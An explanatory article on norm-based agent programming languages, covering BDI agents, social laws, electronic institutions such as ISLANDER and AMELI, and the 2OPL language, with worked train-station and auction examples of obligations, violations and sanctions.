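# Norm-based agent programming languages and the specification of regulated autonomous behaviour

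## Programs made of beliefs and goals, and programs made of norms

An agent programming language is used to write software agents, which are programs that keep running, take in information about an environment and act on it without step-by-step human direction. Several such agents in a shared environment make up a multi-agent system. Most agent languages describe each agent by its beliefs, goals and plans. A smaller family, the norm-based languages, describes what agents must, must not and may do, and what happens when an agent violates a norm, but leaves each agent to choose its own actions. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012), a report on a research seminar, lists coordination, security, electronic commerce and the organisation of agents among the problems for which researchers have proposed norms.

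### What a belief-and-goal program contains

The best-known model of a single agent is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Rao and Georgeff (1995) treat these as the agent's information, motivation and deliberation. In a running program, beliefs are stored facts, desires (or goals) are conditions the agent tries to bring about, and intentions are plans it has committed to but not finished. Anand Rao turned the model into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak, in 1996. Most people who write AgentSpeak today use Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of the language.

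The programmer supplies some initial beliefs, usually a goal or two, and a library of plan rules. Each plan rule has a trigger (the event to which it responds), a context (what the agent must believe for the rule to apply) and a body (a sequence of actions and subgoals). The interpreter then repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs:

1. It reads the sensors and the incoming messages and updates the beliefs. Every change of belief and every new goal goes onto a list of events.
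2. It picks one event from the list.
3. It collects the plan rules whose trigger matches that event.
4. It discards those whose context does not hold under the current beliefs.
5. It chooses one of the remaining rules and adds its body to the intentions. The body for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that raised it, so the agent finishes the subgoal before it returns to the rest.
6. It picks one intention, executes a single step of it, and goes back to the sensors.

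Because the interpreter executes only one step per cycle, the agent can respond to a change in the world halfway through a plan.

The following program is an invented example in the style of AgentSpeak. It controls a passenger who wants to be on a train. In the code, `+!` marks the arrival of a goal, `!` inside a body sets a subgoal, and capital letters are variables.

```
budget(20).
price(4).

!on_train.

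+!on_train : not ticket
    <- !have_ticket;
       !on_train.

+!on_train : ticket & at(concourse)
    <- walk_to_platform;
       !on_train.

+!on_train : ticket & at(platform)
    <- board.

+!have_ticket : price(P) & budget(B) & P <= B
    <- buy_ticket.
```

Suppose the passenger starts in the concourse. The goal `on_train` arrives as an event, and three rules have a matching trigger. Only the rule with the context `not ticket` applies, so its body becomes an intention, whose first step raises the subgoal `have_ticket`. On the next cycle the interpreter finds the rule for that subgoal, binds the price to 4 and the budget to 20, and executes `buy_ticket`. The sensors then report a ticket. The intention's second step raises `on_train` again, and now the rule for a passenger with a ticket in the concourse applies. The passenger walks to the platform, the intention raises `on_train` once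 more, and the passenger boards.

Anyone who reads this program can predict that the passenger will pay before boarding. But no line in it states that passengers must have tickets. The word `ticket` occurs only as a condition for choosing one plan over another, and the condition would look exactly the same if the author had put it there out of respect for the law, from habit, or because a locked gate stood in the way. Another author might write this instead:

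```
!on_train.

+!on_train : at(concourse)
    <- walk_to_platform;
       !on_train.

+!on_train : at(platform)
    <- board.
```

This program is also valid. It is shorter, reaches the same goal, and saves its owner the fare. The station's operator cannot point to an error in it, because the rule it breaks exists only as a step in the first author's plan. There is also nowhere to state that a passenger without a ticket owes a fine. If the operator decides that children travel free, every author has to edit all of their passenger programs.

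In her contribution to the seminar report of Andrighetto and colleagues, Natasha Alechina observed that conventional BDI languages typically lack support for deliberating about obligations, prohibitions, sanctions and deadlines. A well-meaning programmer can encode such considerations by hand, as with the ticket in the first program, but the interpreter treats them like any other belief or plan.

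### Regulating agents that someone else wrote

This matters mainly when more than one person writes the agents. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) explained why designers often can't assume a single programmer. Their example was a project at Stanford to populate a planned building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually, much as they programmed their workstations. The population would also change, and nobody would want to reprogram every robot whenever one arrived or left. Even a lone programmer would still need some method for dealing with the interactions between robots.

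The opposite policy is to let everyone program freely and resolve conflicts as they occur, either through a central controller or through negotiation between the robots involved. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not object to either method in itself, but they worried that without advance constraints, requests to resolve conflicts might overwhelm the controller, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

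*Normative Programming* (Hübner, 2015), a set of lecture slides, describes a stronger version of the difficulty. In an open system, agents enter and leave freely, and the designer cannot know in advance how many there will be, how they will behave or how they will use shared resources. The designer therefore needs a way to regulate agents without writing or seeing their code. The regulation also must not prescribe plans, because the agents' developers have their own purposes and know things about their tasks that the designer does not. For example, a station operator needs passengers to pay their fares, but does not need to dictate whether they buy tickets at a machine or through a friend.

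### Social laws: removing actions in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that a designer should choose a set of *social laws* before the system runs. Their simplest example is a convention that every robot keeps to the right of the path. If all robots follow it, they avoid head-on collisions without a central controller and without communicating with each other.

In the formal model, a *constraint* is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ is the most general condition under which the law prohibits that action. A *social law* is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. For the station, one constraint might pair boarding with having no ticket. A *legal plan* assigns to every state an action that the law does not prohibit there. Each agent's programmer may choose any legal plan.

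Shoham and Tennenholtz also made the set of possible next states depend on the law in force, as well as on the current state and the action. A stricter law can only shrink that set. For example, the result of turning left at a junction normally depends on what every other driver is doing, so a planner who knows nothing about the others can predict only "a completed turn or a collision". Under the right traffic rules, a collision is no longer possible, and the planner can count on completing the turn.

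Each added constraint leaves agents with fewer actions to plan with. To decide how strict the law should be, the designer picks a set of *focal states* that agents may need to move between. A law is *useful* if, for every pair of focal states, some legal plan is certain to lead from one to the other whatever the other agents do. Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of states grows. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not think this ruled out the approach, because the designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts. They also identified restricted cases that a computer can solve efficiently, for instance when an agent's state consists of a few components and only a handful of laws affect each one.

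Their traffic laws for robots on a square grid of *n* rows and *n* columns show how much the choice of law matters. One law sends every robot along a fixed snaking route through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring square, and its programmer has nothing left to decide. A more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, with priority rules at the junctions. If robots can sense their immediate neighbours and there are far fewer robots than rows, a trip that would take *t* time units on an empty grid takes *t* + 2*n* plus a term that becomes negligible on large grids. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid, and each programmer can still choose destinations and the order of visits.

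This approach does a good deal to regulate agents without prescribing their plans, but much less to deal with code the designer cannot see. Its guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law, and the formal model cannot represent violations. When the law prohibits an action in some state, the set of next states is empty. There is therefore no state in which a passenger has boarded without a ticket, and a rule about fines would have nothing to refer to. Shoham and Tennenholtz called the assumption that every programmer obeys "law-abiding citizenship", counted it among the harder ones to relax, and asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents.

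The assumption that agents will obey is weakest when they have different owners. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory takes obedience to the designer's law for granted, and that some laws might be irrational when each agent has its own designer. For example, the passenger program without a ticket serves its author better by ignoring the rule. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) still introduced a social law as one "which the agents shall obey". Assuming obedience is fine in some settings, such as a warehouse with one owner, but in an open marketplace it leaves most of the problem unaddressed.

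### Norms, violations and the facts they rest on

Norm-based languages assume that agents can disobey. A *norm* is an explicit statement of what an agent must, must not or may do. Hübner, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, lists its usual elements: when it applies, to whom, whether it obliges, prohibits or permits, what it aims at, and optionally a sanction. His example is an auction rule that requires the winning bidder to pay the offer or else pay a fine. Many norms also have a deadline.

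An *obligation* requires an agent to bring something about, and a *prohibition* requires it to avoid something. A *permission* leaves the agent free to do something, which matters mainly where a prohibition would otherwise apply, as when staff may stand on the platform without a ticket. Most norms are general and conditional. When a particular agent meets the condition, the general norm produces a *detached norm*, a concrete obligation or prohibition for that agent. For example, this bidder must pay this sum by Friday because they won this auction.

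Not everything that people call a norm takes this form. The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, which Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) edited after the seminar, separates norms that an authority creates from those that emerge from shared expectations about normal behaviour. Norm-based programming languages deal mostly with norms that somebody has written down.

There are two broad ways to implement such a norm. *Regimentation* makes violations impossible. For example, a gate that opens only for a valid ticket regiments the rule against entering without one, and a social law does the same in the specification by removing the forbidden action. *Enforcement* leaves violations possible but detects them and responds with *sanctions*, such as fines or loss of reputation. Some languages also treat rewards for compliance as sanctions.

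Even a designer who regiments every norm that can be regimented will have many left to enforce. According to the same chapter in the book by Andrighetto and colleagues, a barrier can block a prohibited action, but ruling out breaches of an obligation would require forcing the agent to act, and an autonomous agent makes that decision itself. The designer can instead arrange the consequences, so that the buyer pays because the seller will not ship the goods otherwise. Designers can get closer to full regimentation by forcing all interaction into rigid patterns that something outside the agents controls, but this leaves little autonomy to regulate.

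Enforcement has its own weakness because sanctions work only as incentives. An agent that values catching the train more than avoiding the fine will board without a ticket, and it may be right to do so from its own point of view.

Before anyone can impose a sanction, someone has to establish that a violation took place. A camera records only that a person is on the platform, which is a *brute fact*, a fact about the shared environment. The violation is an *institutional fact*, which holds only under the rules of some system. A *counts-as rule* connects the two, for example by specifying that being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation. Similarly, centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, then certain people's promissory notes did too, and now most money is data in computers. The connection between physical things and their status changed, and a programmer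 who writes counts-as rules explicitly can change that connection without changing the sensors or the sanctions.

A forbidden act can also create an institutional fact. Suppose a church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest who performs the ceremony without the promise breaks the rule and may face a penalty, but the couple are validly married. The priest lacks permission but has the *power* to create the marriage. A model that deletes forbidden actions cannot describe this case, because it has no state in which the ceremony took place.

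### Obligations in the first agent-oriented language

Obligation was part of agent-oriented programming from the start, not a later repair to belief-and-goal languages. Shoham (1993) named the approach in *Agent-oriented programming* and built it on obligation rather than on desire or intention. The basic components of an agent's state in his framework are beliefs, capabilities and obligations. An obligation always has a holder and a party to whom it is owed, and Shoham defined a decision as an obligation that an agent owes to itself. The party to whom an obligation is owed can release the holder from it, so an agent can drop its own decisions at will but cannot unilaterally drop what it owes to others.

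Shoham built the language AGENT-0 on these ideas, and in it he calls obligations commitments. The programmer writes rules that specify when the agent takes on a new commitment, usually in response to a request. In his airline example, an agent that confirms a reservation commits to issuing a boarding pass an hour before the flight. On every cycle, the interpreter reads the messages, updates beliefs and commitments, and then executes the commitments that are due. The agent's program has no influence on that last step.

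An AGENT-0 agent has obligations but cannot decide against fulfilling one when it comes due, so they work more like scheduled actions than rules it might break. The interpreter deletes an obligation when the other party withdraws the request, or when a change of belief means the agent can no longer perform the action. Shoham recommended that the agent then notify whoever was relying on it, but AGENT-0 does not enforce this. The language also has no sanctions and no third party that tracks what agents owe one another.

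Shoham also considered richer arrangements. In one of his scenarios, a welding robot has promised its day to one worker when a colleague brings in urgent cars. The first worker refuses to release the robot, so the plant's coordinating program overrules him and divides the robot's time between them. In his closing discussion, Shoham wrote that a society of agents needs global constraints in the form of social rules and roles, and he pointed to his work with Tennenholtz on social laws. The two families of languages have a common ancestor and differ mainly in how they handle obligations.

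### Norms outside the agent and norms inside it

Hübner distinguishes two levels at which a programmer can place norms. At the system level, a platform manages them independently of the agents, through regimentation and enforcement. At the agent level, each agent has to recognise norms, adopt them, comply with them and perhaps revise them.

The *organisation* is the part of a multi-agent system that holds the norms outside the agents and tracks their state. At the railway station, it would contain the ticket rule, the counts-as rule that identifies a violation and the rule that imposes the fine. The language 2OPL handles the example this way. The approach works however the passengers are programmed, so the second passenger program above could run unchanged, and the organisation would fine its owner.

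A *norm-aware agent* represents the norms that apply to it and weighs them, along with its goals and the likely sanctions, before choosing a plan. An agent written in N-2APL, for example, can work out whether a sanction is worth accepting. Such an agent can adapt when a norm changes without its author having to rewrite its plans. But this approach can't control agents whose authors leave the norms out, so, like a social law, it depends on the authors' goodwill.

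The two arrangements combine well, and fines work better when passengers can take them into account beforehand. That is one reason to keep norms as explicit data while the system runs. Hübner notes that if the designer uses norms only at design time and compiles them away, agents cannot reason about them and nobody can change them later.

When norms are placed outside the agents, enforcing them depends on observation. An organisation can punish only the violations it detects, and to detect them it needs access to the relevant brute facts. Hübner lists this among the open issues under the label "big brother", asking how the platform is to get all the data and process so much of it in time. This is manageable for a station with one camera and one platform. In a large open system, the designer no longer has to assume that every agent obeys, but does have to assume that the organisation can observe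 enough of what the agents do.

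## Electronic institutions: ISLANDER, AMELI and rules for normative positions

An organisation can observe everything it needs to if agents can act only by sending messages through it. Researchers at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute built *electronic institutions* on this principle. Their usual model is an auction house, where a buyer can raise a hand to take the lot on offer, and anything else the buyer does counts as silence. The house also makes sure that the winning buyer pays and the seller gets the money.

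To reproduce this in software, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, assume that every interaction is a message and that only the participants' messages change the shared environment. The institution does not regulate what agents do or agree outside it.

### Roles, scenes and transitions

Every agent plays some role, such as buyer or seller. The institution reserves certain roles, such as admitting buyers, for its own agents, and outside agents can never play them.

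The institution's activities take place in *scenes*, which are conversations with fixed protocols. The designer draws each protocol as a graph. Its nodes are the states of the conversation, and each arrow is labelled with either a message pattern or a timeout. The pattern gives the type of message (such as a request or a promise), the sender, the receiver and the form of the content, with variables for details such as the price. When an agent sends a matching message, the values in the message fill the variables, and constraints on later arrows can refer to them. In an English auction, for example, a constraint can require each bid to exceed the last. The designer also sets how many agents may play each role and at which states they may enter or leave.

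*Transitions* connect the scenes. A buyer who has finished in the auction scene moves to a transition, which determines where buyers may go next. Some transitions offer a choice of scenes, and others make agents wait until they can proceed together. For example, *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a market where traders wait in a meeting room until enough of them want to trade the same commodity. A staff agent then opens a trading room, and each trader enters it as a buyer or a seller.

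The last component is a set of norms that link messages in one scene to obligations in another. For instance, a buyer who accepts an offer in the trading room must later send a payment message.

### Specifying an institution in ISLANDER

In ISLANDER, a graphical editor, the designer draws the scenes and the network that connects them, and types the message patterns and norms into forms. ISLANDER then checks the specification for structural errors: references to undefined elements, scenes that some role cannot reach, and points where an agent would get stuck before the final scene. It also checks that agents can reach the scenes in which they would have to fulfil their obligations. If buyers had to pay in a scene they could not enter, ISLANDER would report the error before any buyer incurred the obligation.

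The specification covers what buyers can say and when, but whoever programs a buyer decides how much it bids. Arcos and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the institution with different populations of agents before opening it to outsiders. Once the designer is satisfied, ISLANDER exports the specification as a file.

### One bid through AMELI

AMELI is the program that reads this file and runs the institution. It consists of software agents. A *scene manager* supervises each running scene, a transition manager looks after each transition, and one institution manager admits newcomers and starts new scenes. Each outside agent also gets a *governor*, and can reach the managers and other outside agents only through it. Outside agents can work in any way internally, as long as they can open a connection to their governors.

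Suppose a buyer in the trading room wants to submit a demand for five units at 18 euros:

1. The buyer sends its governor a request to utter this message in this scene. The governor confirms that the request is well formed.
2. The governor forwards the message to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager looks at the arrows that leave the scene's current state. It checks whether the message matches one of their patterns and satisfies the constraints there.
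4. If so, the scene manager moves the scene to its next state, stores the values and sends the message to the governors of the addressees, who pass it on.
5. The buyer's governor reports success.

Esteva and colleagues show a run in which a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for zero units at 18 euros. This violated a constraint in the specification, so the scene manager rejected the message, and BIGWire's governor reported the failure. The other traders never received the demand. A bid sent at a point where the scene has no arrow for bids would also be rejected. AMELI's monitoring tool shows rejected attempts to the operator, but there is no penalty for them.

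Governors handle obligations separately. When a buyer accepts an offer, a rule in its governor adds the payment to a list of pending obligations. It also creates a second rule, filled in with the details of that sale, which is triggered by the payment message. When that message arrives, the governor removes the obligation and the second rule. An agent can ask for its list at any time. Esteva and colleagues describe no deadline for these obligations and no sanction for leaving one unfulfilled.

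### Rules for normative positions

A scene's protocol determines which messages make sense at a given point, but some of them may still be inappropriate for a particular agent. For example, agents can normally leave a payment scene, but a buyer who still owes money should not. In 2005, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues proposed a separate language for the norms that govern such cases in *Norm-Oriented Programming Language for Electronic Institutions*. They called it a "machine language" because they expected others to build more convenient languages on top of it. They developed it further in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2008).

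The language keeps track of each agent's *normative position*, meaning its current permissions, prohibitions and obligations. These are entries in a shared database, the institutional state, alongside records of messages and facts such as each agent's credit. The most important entries concern a message `M` at state `W` of scene `S`:

- `att(S,W,M)`: an agent has attempted to send `M`.
- `utt(S,W,M)`: the institution has accepted `M`.
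- `per(S,W,M)`, `prh(S,W,M)` and `obl(S,W,M)`: `M` is permitted, prohibited or obligatory.

The distinction between attempts and accepted messages is what makes the language more flexible than a filter. Agents can attempt anything, and the designer's rules determine what comes of it. A rule has conditions on the left and updates on the right:

```
Rule       ::= Conditions ~> Updates
Conditions ::= Conditions & Conditions
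             | Conditions || Conditions
             | not(Conditions)
             | formula
             | sat(constraints)
             | x = {formula | Conditions}
Updates    ::= Update, Updates | Update
Update     ::= add(formula) | del(formula)
```

The symbols `&` and `||` stand for "and" and "or". The `sat` test checks whether given constraints are compatible with those already in the state. The brace construct collects every entry that meets a condition, which an auctioneer needs to count bids. Agents add their attempts to the state, and after a set interval the interpreter applies the rules until no more fire. The agents then respond to the new state, and the cycle repeats.

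With constraints, an obligation can set limits rather than exact values. For instance, a buyer may have to pay at least a certain price before a certain time. In the 2005 version, rules could only add constraints, so they could bring a deadline forward but not postpone it. In the 2008 version, rules can also delete constraints, so they can extend deadlines.

Here is an example in slightly simplified notation, based on a car sale in the 2008 paper. Agent `ag3` has agreed to buy a car from `ag4` for 1,200 euros. The state contains these entries:

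```
obl(payment, w4, pay(ag3, ag4, Price, T1))
prh(payment, w2, leave(ag3, T2))
credit(ag3, 3000)
Price >= 1200
T1 < 20
```

The buyer must pay at least 1,200 before time 20 and may not leave the payment scene. Suppose the designer has included these two rules:

```
att(S,W,M) & per(S,W,M) & not(prh(S,W,M))
    ~> del(att(S,W,M)), add(utt(S,W,M))

att(S,W,M) & prh(S,W,M) & sender(M,A)
    & credit(A,C) & C2 = C * 0.9
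    ~> del(att(S,W,M)), del(credit(A,C)), add(credit(A,C2))
```

The first rule turns an attempt into an accepted message if the agent has permission and no prohibition applies. The second takes 10% of an agent's credit for attempting something prohibited. A third fines agents 20 euros for missing a deadline.

At time 15, the buyer asks to leave. The attempt enters the state and matches the prohibition, so the second rule reduces the buyer's credit from 3,000 to 2,700 and deletes the attempt. No accepted message results, so the buyer stays in the scene. The buyer then does nothing until time 20. The obligation is still in the state and its deadline has passed, so the third rule transfers 20 euros from the buyer's credit to the institution, leaving 2,680. It also records the sanction, because otherwise its conditions would still hold and it would fine the buyer repeatedly. If the buyer had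 paid in time, another rule would have deleted the obligation.

The ban on leaving would remain after the payment, however, because every entry stays in the state until some rule deletes it. The same problem affects an auction rule in the 2008 paper, which prohibits a buyer from bidding on an item if the current price exceeds the buyer's credit. In this Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody bids. As printed, the prohibition covers bids at any price and none of the auction rules removes it, so the buyer would remain barred even after the price fell within their credit. Limiting the ban to prices above the buyer's credit would fix this. García-Camino and colleagues warn that designers must consider the combined effect of all their rules, and acknowledge that nobody had yet studied how easy the language is to use.

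The language lets the designer decide how permissions, prohibitions and obligations interact. If a message is both obligatory and prohibited, for example, a rule can let it through or raise an exception for the institution to resolve. If the designer writes no rule for the case, the prohibition takes precedence.

### Why the rules refer only to observable actions

The rules refer to messages, credit, times and normative positions, but never to an agent's beliefs or goals. García-Camino and colleagues left these out because they had open systems in mind, where an institution has no access to agents' beliefs and goals, and some agents may not have any in the sense of a BDI program. An institution could not apply a rule against bidding without intending to pay, but it can check whether a buyer's credit covers the price.

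García-Camino and colleagues object to one earlier model of norms because it assumes that all participants share a predetermined architecture. But they regard their approach as a complement to belief-and-goal programming.

Restricting the rules to messages also solves much of the "big brother" problem that Hübner raised. Since every regulated interaction goes through the platform, the interpreter can treat anything missing from the state as false. For example, if the state contains no payment message, the buyer has not paid.

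This works less well for events outside the conversation, which the institution can record only through messages that report them. If a seller reports having shipped a car, the report goes on record whether or not the car was shipped. Someone trustworthy has to ensure that the messages match what happened, as the staff of a real auction house do when they handle the fish. The institution also can't distinguish an honest mistake from attempted fraud. BIGWire's demand for zero units may have been a bug in its program. The difference hardly matters if the only consequence is a rejected message, but it matters more once the institution imposes fines.

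### Can agents violate the norms?

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues object in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* that agents can never violate norms in ISLANDER and AMELI. In their view, the system relies entirely on regimentation, which greatly reduces the agents' autonomy.

This is correct as a description of the scene protocols, and the researchers behind electronic institutions had already conceded the point. In 2005, García-Camino and colleagues noted that the existing system rejects illegal messages and therefore cannot punish agents for them. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007), Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that implementations at the time mostly constrained behaviour and so severely limited autonomy.

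Obligations are less clear-cut. Esteva and colleagues describe nothing in AMELI that forces a buyer to send a payment. But Arcos and colleagues claim that the institution guarantees the fulfilment of commitments, and García-Camino and colleagues report that agents had to fulfil an obligation the first time they reached the relevant point in the relevant scene. On either account, the system cannot represent a broken obligation, so an unpaid debt is only pending. The criticism therefore holds for obligations too, although "can never be violated" overstates how well the published mechanism enforces payment.

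The rule language answers much of the objection. The deadline rule in the car sale is enforcement, because the buyer fails to pay on time and the institution responds afterwards. The fine for trying to leave is only partly enforcement, because the institution punishes the attempt but still blocks the act. García-Camino and colleagues also give a rule that accepts a message even if a prohibition applies. In their example, one agent passes on private information about another, and the message reaches its recipient. They add that the institution can still punish the sender. But their fining rule and their accepting rule both delete the attempt, so whichever fires first prevents the other from applying. A designer who wants to deliver the message and fine the sender would have to write a single rule that does both.

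In their auction, suppose a buyer with 100 euros of credit is the only bidder at a price of 120. Under the preventive rule, the buyer has no right to bid, so the message has no effect. Under the punitive rule, the institution accepts the bid, finds that the buyer cannot pay, deducts 10% of the price (12 euros) and obliges the auctioneer to restart at 144. The 2008 paper includes both rules in one specification, but they don't work together because the punitive rule applies only after an unaffordable bid is accepted, which the preventive rule stops from happening.

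The extension leaves one layer of regimentation in place. When García-Camino and colleagues described their work on connecting the rules to AMELI, AMELI still checked whether an attempt made sense under the scene's protocol before running the rules. A designer can therefore let agents break a norm about leaving or bidding, but agents still can't take an action that the protocol doesn't include. They also can't evade fines as long as their credit is an entry in the institution's own records.

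For some norms, such as the one against unaffordable bids, it is better to make violations impossible. The institution already has a record of the buyer's credit, so it can easily check a bid in advance. If it accepts an unaffordable bid, everyone else has to repeat the round at a higher price. The fine is also least effective against the buyers most likely to incur it. A buyer with 5 euros of credit would end up with minus 7, and the published rule includes no way to collect the debt.

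Speed and fairness can also justify regimentation, which makes violations impossible rather than punishing them afterwards. Arcos and colleagues describe MASFIT, a system built with ISLANDER and AMELI that lets software agents bid remotely in Mediterranean fish auctions alongside the buyers in the hall. The price falls four times a second until somebody bids. If the institution accepted an invalid bid and fined the bidder later, the bid would already have interrupted the sale. Dastani and colleagues also use regimentation where they consider a violation serious enough. Their example program makes it impossible to board a train without a ticket.

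The case for tolerating violations is strongest when the designer can't foresee every situation. García-Camino and colleagues point out that a forbidden action sometimes brings benefits that outweigh the penalty, including benefits to others that no designer anticipated. Yet they also consider it safer to permit a known set of actions and prohibit everything else by default, because unexpected actions may be risky. These positions conflict, but a designer can act on both. The institution can block actions whose effects nobody has assessed, or whose damage a fine would not repair, and fine violations that it understands and can tolerate.

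## 2OPL: violations detected and sanctioned outside the agent

In 2008, Dastani and colleagues published a small language in which a designer chooses, for each norm, whether to block violations or fine them. The language became 2OPL (Organisation Oriented Programming Language). The project's public page, SourceForge's *2OPL* (2010), hosts an interpreter based on Prolog.

Electronic institutions regulate messages, but a 2OPL organisation regulates whatever agents do in a shared environment. It needs only a reference to each agent's executable program, written in any language, to observe the agent's external actions, which are those that affect the environment. The organisation calculates the effect of each action, checks whether the result violates a norm, and imposes any sanction. Dastani and colleagues compare this to automatic traffic control, because a sanction always follows a violation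 if there is a rule for it, without a police agent having to notice the violation or decide how to respond.

### The train-station program

This is their main example, slightly reordered and with comments added after the `#` signs. A minus sign means "not".

```
Agents:          passenger PassProg 1

Facts:           {-ticket, -in_train, -at_platform}

Effects:
  # pay at the machine
  {-ticket} buy_ticket {ticket}
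  # walk onto the platform
  {-at_platform} enter {at_platform}
  # get on the train
  {at_platform, -in_train} embark {in_train, -at_platform}

Counts-as rules:
  # tolerated, but fined
  {at_platform, -ticket} => {viol1}
  # never allowed to happen
  {in_train, -ticket} => {viol⊥}

Sanction rules:
  # a fine of 10 euros
  {viol1} => {fined10}
```

The first line creates one passenger, whose code is in the file `PassProg`. The passenger starts outside the station without a ticket. Each entry under `Effects` specifies what must hold before an action and what changes after it. For example, boarding requires the passenger to be on the platform and not yet in the train.

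The counts-as rules derive institutional facts, which in this program are all violations. Sanction rules derive new brute facts from violations. A passenger on the platform without a ticket commits the violation `viol1` and is fined 10 euros. The other counts-as rule derives `viol⊥`, a reserved symbol that the organisation never allows to become true.

### Two passengers

When a passenger tries to act, the organisation goes through these steps:

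1. It checks that the action's precondition holds under the current brute facts.
2. It works out what the brute facts would be after the action. Call this set *B′*.
3. It applies the counts-as rules to *B′* until nothing new follows. The institutional facts that result form the set *N′*.
4. If *N′* contains `viol⊥`, the action doesn't take place and the state stays as it was.
5. Otherwise, it applies the sanction rules to *N′*. This yields a set *S* of new brute facts.
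6. If *S* is consistent with *B′*, the action takes place and the sanctions take effect.

In symbols, if *B* and *N* are the current brute and institutional facts, the transition is

(*B*, *N*) → (*B′* ∪ *S*, *N′*)

The organisation calculates the new state without using the old institutional facts *N*. It derives violations from scratch after every action, whereas brute facts persist until an action changes them.

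Suppose a passenger enters without a ticket, then buys one and boards:

| Action | Brute facts afterwards | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `-at_platform`, `-in_train`, `-ticket` | none |
| `enter` | `at_platform`, `-in_train`, `-ticket`, `fined10` | `viol1` |
| `buy_ticket` | `at_platform`, `-in_train`, `ticket`, `fined10` | none |
| `embark` | `-at_platform`, `in_train`, `ticket`, `fined10` | none |

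Buying the ticket ends the violation because the first counts-as rule no longer applies. The fine remains because it is a brute fact and none of the three actions removes it.

A second passenger enters without a ticket and tries to board straight away. Entering has the same result as before, including the fine. The precondition for boarding also holds, so the organisation computes the brute facts that boarding would produce, in which the passenger is in the train without a ticket. The second counts-as rule derives `viol⊥` from these facts, so the passenger stays on the platform.

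The program therefore enforces one norm and regiments the other, using the same kind of rule for both. Switching between them takes very little work. Dastani and colleagues actually introduce boarding without a ticket as a more serious violation with a higher fine, and only the program makes it impossible. To get the version with the higher fine, a designer would change the second counts-as rule and add a sanction rule:

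```
{in_train, -ticket} => {viol2}
{viol2} => {fined50}
```

The second passenger could then board and would owe both fines. The passengers' own code stays the same.

This first version of the language limits what sanctions can express. A fact is either in the state or not, so a passenger who breaks the same rule twice still has only one `fined10`. A sanction also can't reverse an existing fact. Suppose the designer wants fare dodgers to lose their loyalty cards. For a passenger who has a card, the sanction rule would add `-loyalty_card` to a state that already contains `loyalty_card`. The transition rule excludes contradictory states, so the norm would prevent this passenger from entering without a ticket instead of sanctioning them for it, as the designer intended.

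*On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) adds variables to the language, so that a single rule covers every passenger and a fine such as `fined(X,25)` records who owes how much. It also moves the rules that make violations impossible into a separate part of the program.

### Norms with deadlines

The counts-as rules above apply to one state at a time. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer point out in *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?* that this isn't enough for a norm such as "a passenger ought to buy a ticket while on the train". A passenger who has just boarded without a ticket may still comply, so the organisation has to consider the whole journey. Their version adds temporal operators such as "eventually" and "until", along with roles and rewards.

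Later work uses a simpler form. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in the survey *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, write a conditional obligation as

(*cond*, O(φ), *d*, *san*)

When the condition *cond* becomes true, the norm produces a detached obligation to bring about φ before the deadline *d*. If φ has not been brought about by *d*, the sanction *san* applies. A conditional prohibition has P(φ) in place of O(φ), and an agent violates it by bringing about φ before *d*. Detached norms stay in force until the agent obeys or violates them, even if *cond* stops being true.

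The ticket norm could become

(`in_train`, O(`ticket`), `at_next_stop`, `fined10`)

Boarding without a ticket now creates an obligation rather than a violation. A passenger who buys a ticket on board fulfils the obligation, and one who reaches the next stop without a ticket gets the fine. Being at that stop without a ticket isn't always a violation, since someone may have walked there. The organisation therefore has to keep a record, but only of which detached norms are in force.

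### When the organisation applies its rules

In the basic language, the organisation checks every action as soon as it happens. Aştefănoaei and colleagues call this almost Orwellian. They say "almost" because a sanction can itself cause a violation that the organisation misses. In their example, a driver runs a red light, and the fine is taken directly from the driver's bank account. This puts the account below the bank's debt limit, which is a second violation with its own fee. The organisation doesn't detect the second violation because it has already applied the counts-as rules for that step.

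Aştefănoaei and colleagues conclude that the bank's fee can never apply. That seems too strong, because the debt is a brute fact that remains in the environment, so the organisation would detect it after the next action unless that action clears it. Under their stricter transition rule, the organisation detects the debt immediately by alternating between counts-as rules and sanction rules until nothing new follows. This process may never stop if each sanction creates a fact that triggers another violation, so they restrict the form of the rules.

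They also consider more lenient schedules. In one, the organisation records violations immediately but imposes sanctions later, as a supermarket might after reviewing its camera footage. In the most lenient, it also checks for violations only from time to time, so a customer could take a product without paying and go undetected by putting it back before the next check. To ensure that lasting violations are punished, Aştefănoaei and colleagues add a fairness condition, which requires the organisation to eventually apply any rule that remains applicable.

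### Organisations that each see part of the environment

Checking every action from one place becomes difficult in a large system. Testerink (2012), in *Norms for Distributed Organizations*, gives the example of a road network where the cars are agents and sensors at electronic road signs detect each car's identity, lane and speed. More traffic means more norms to check, municipalities may want to maintain their own rules, and sending all the sensor data to a central computer would be slow. Testerink therefore extends 2OPL so that each road segment has its own suborganisation, which observes and controls only that segment.

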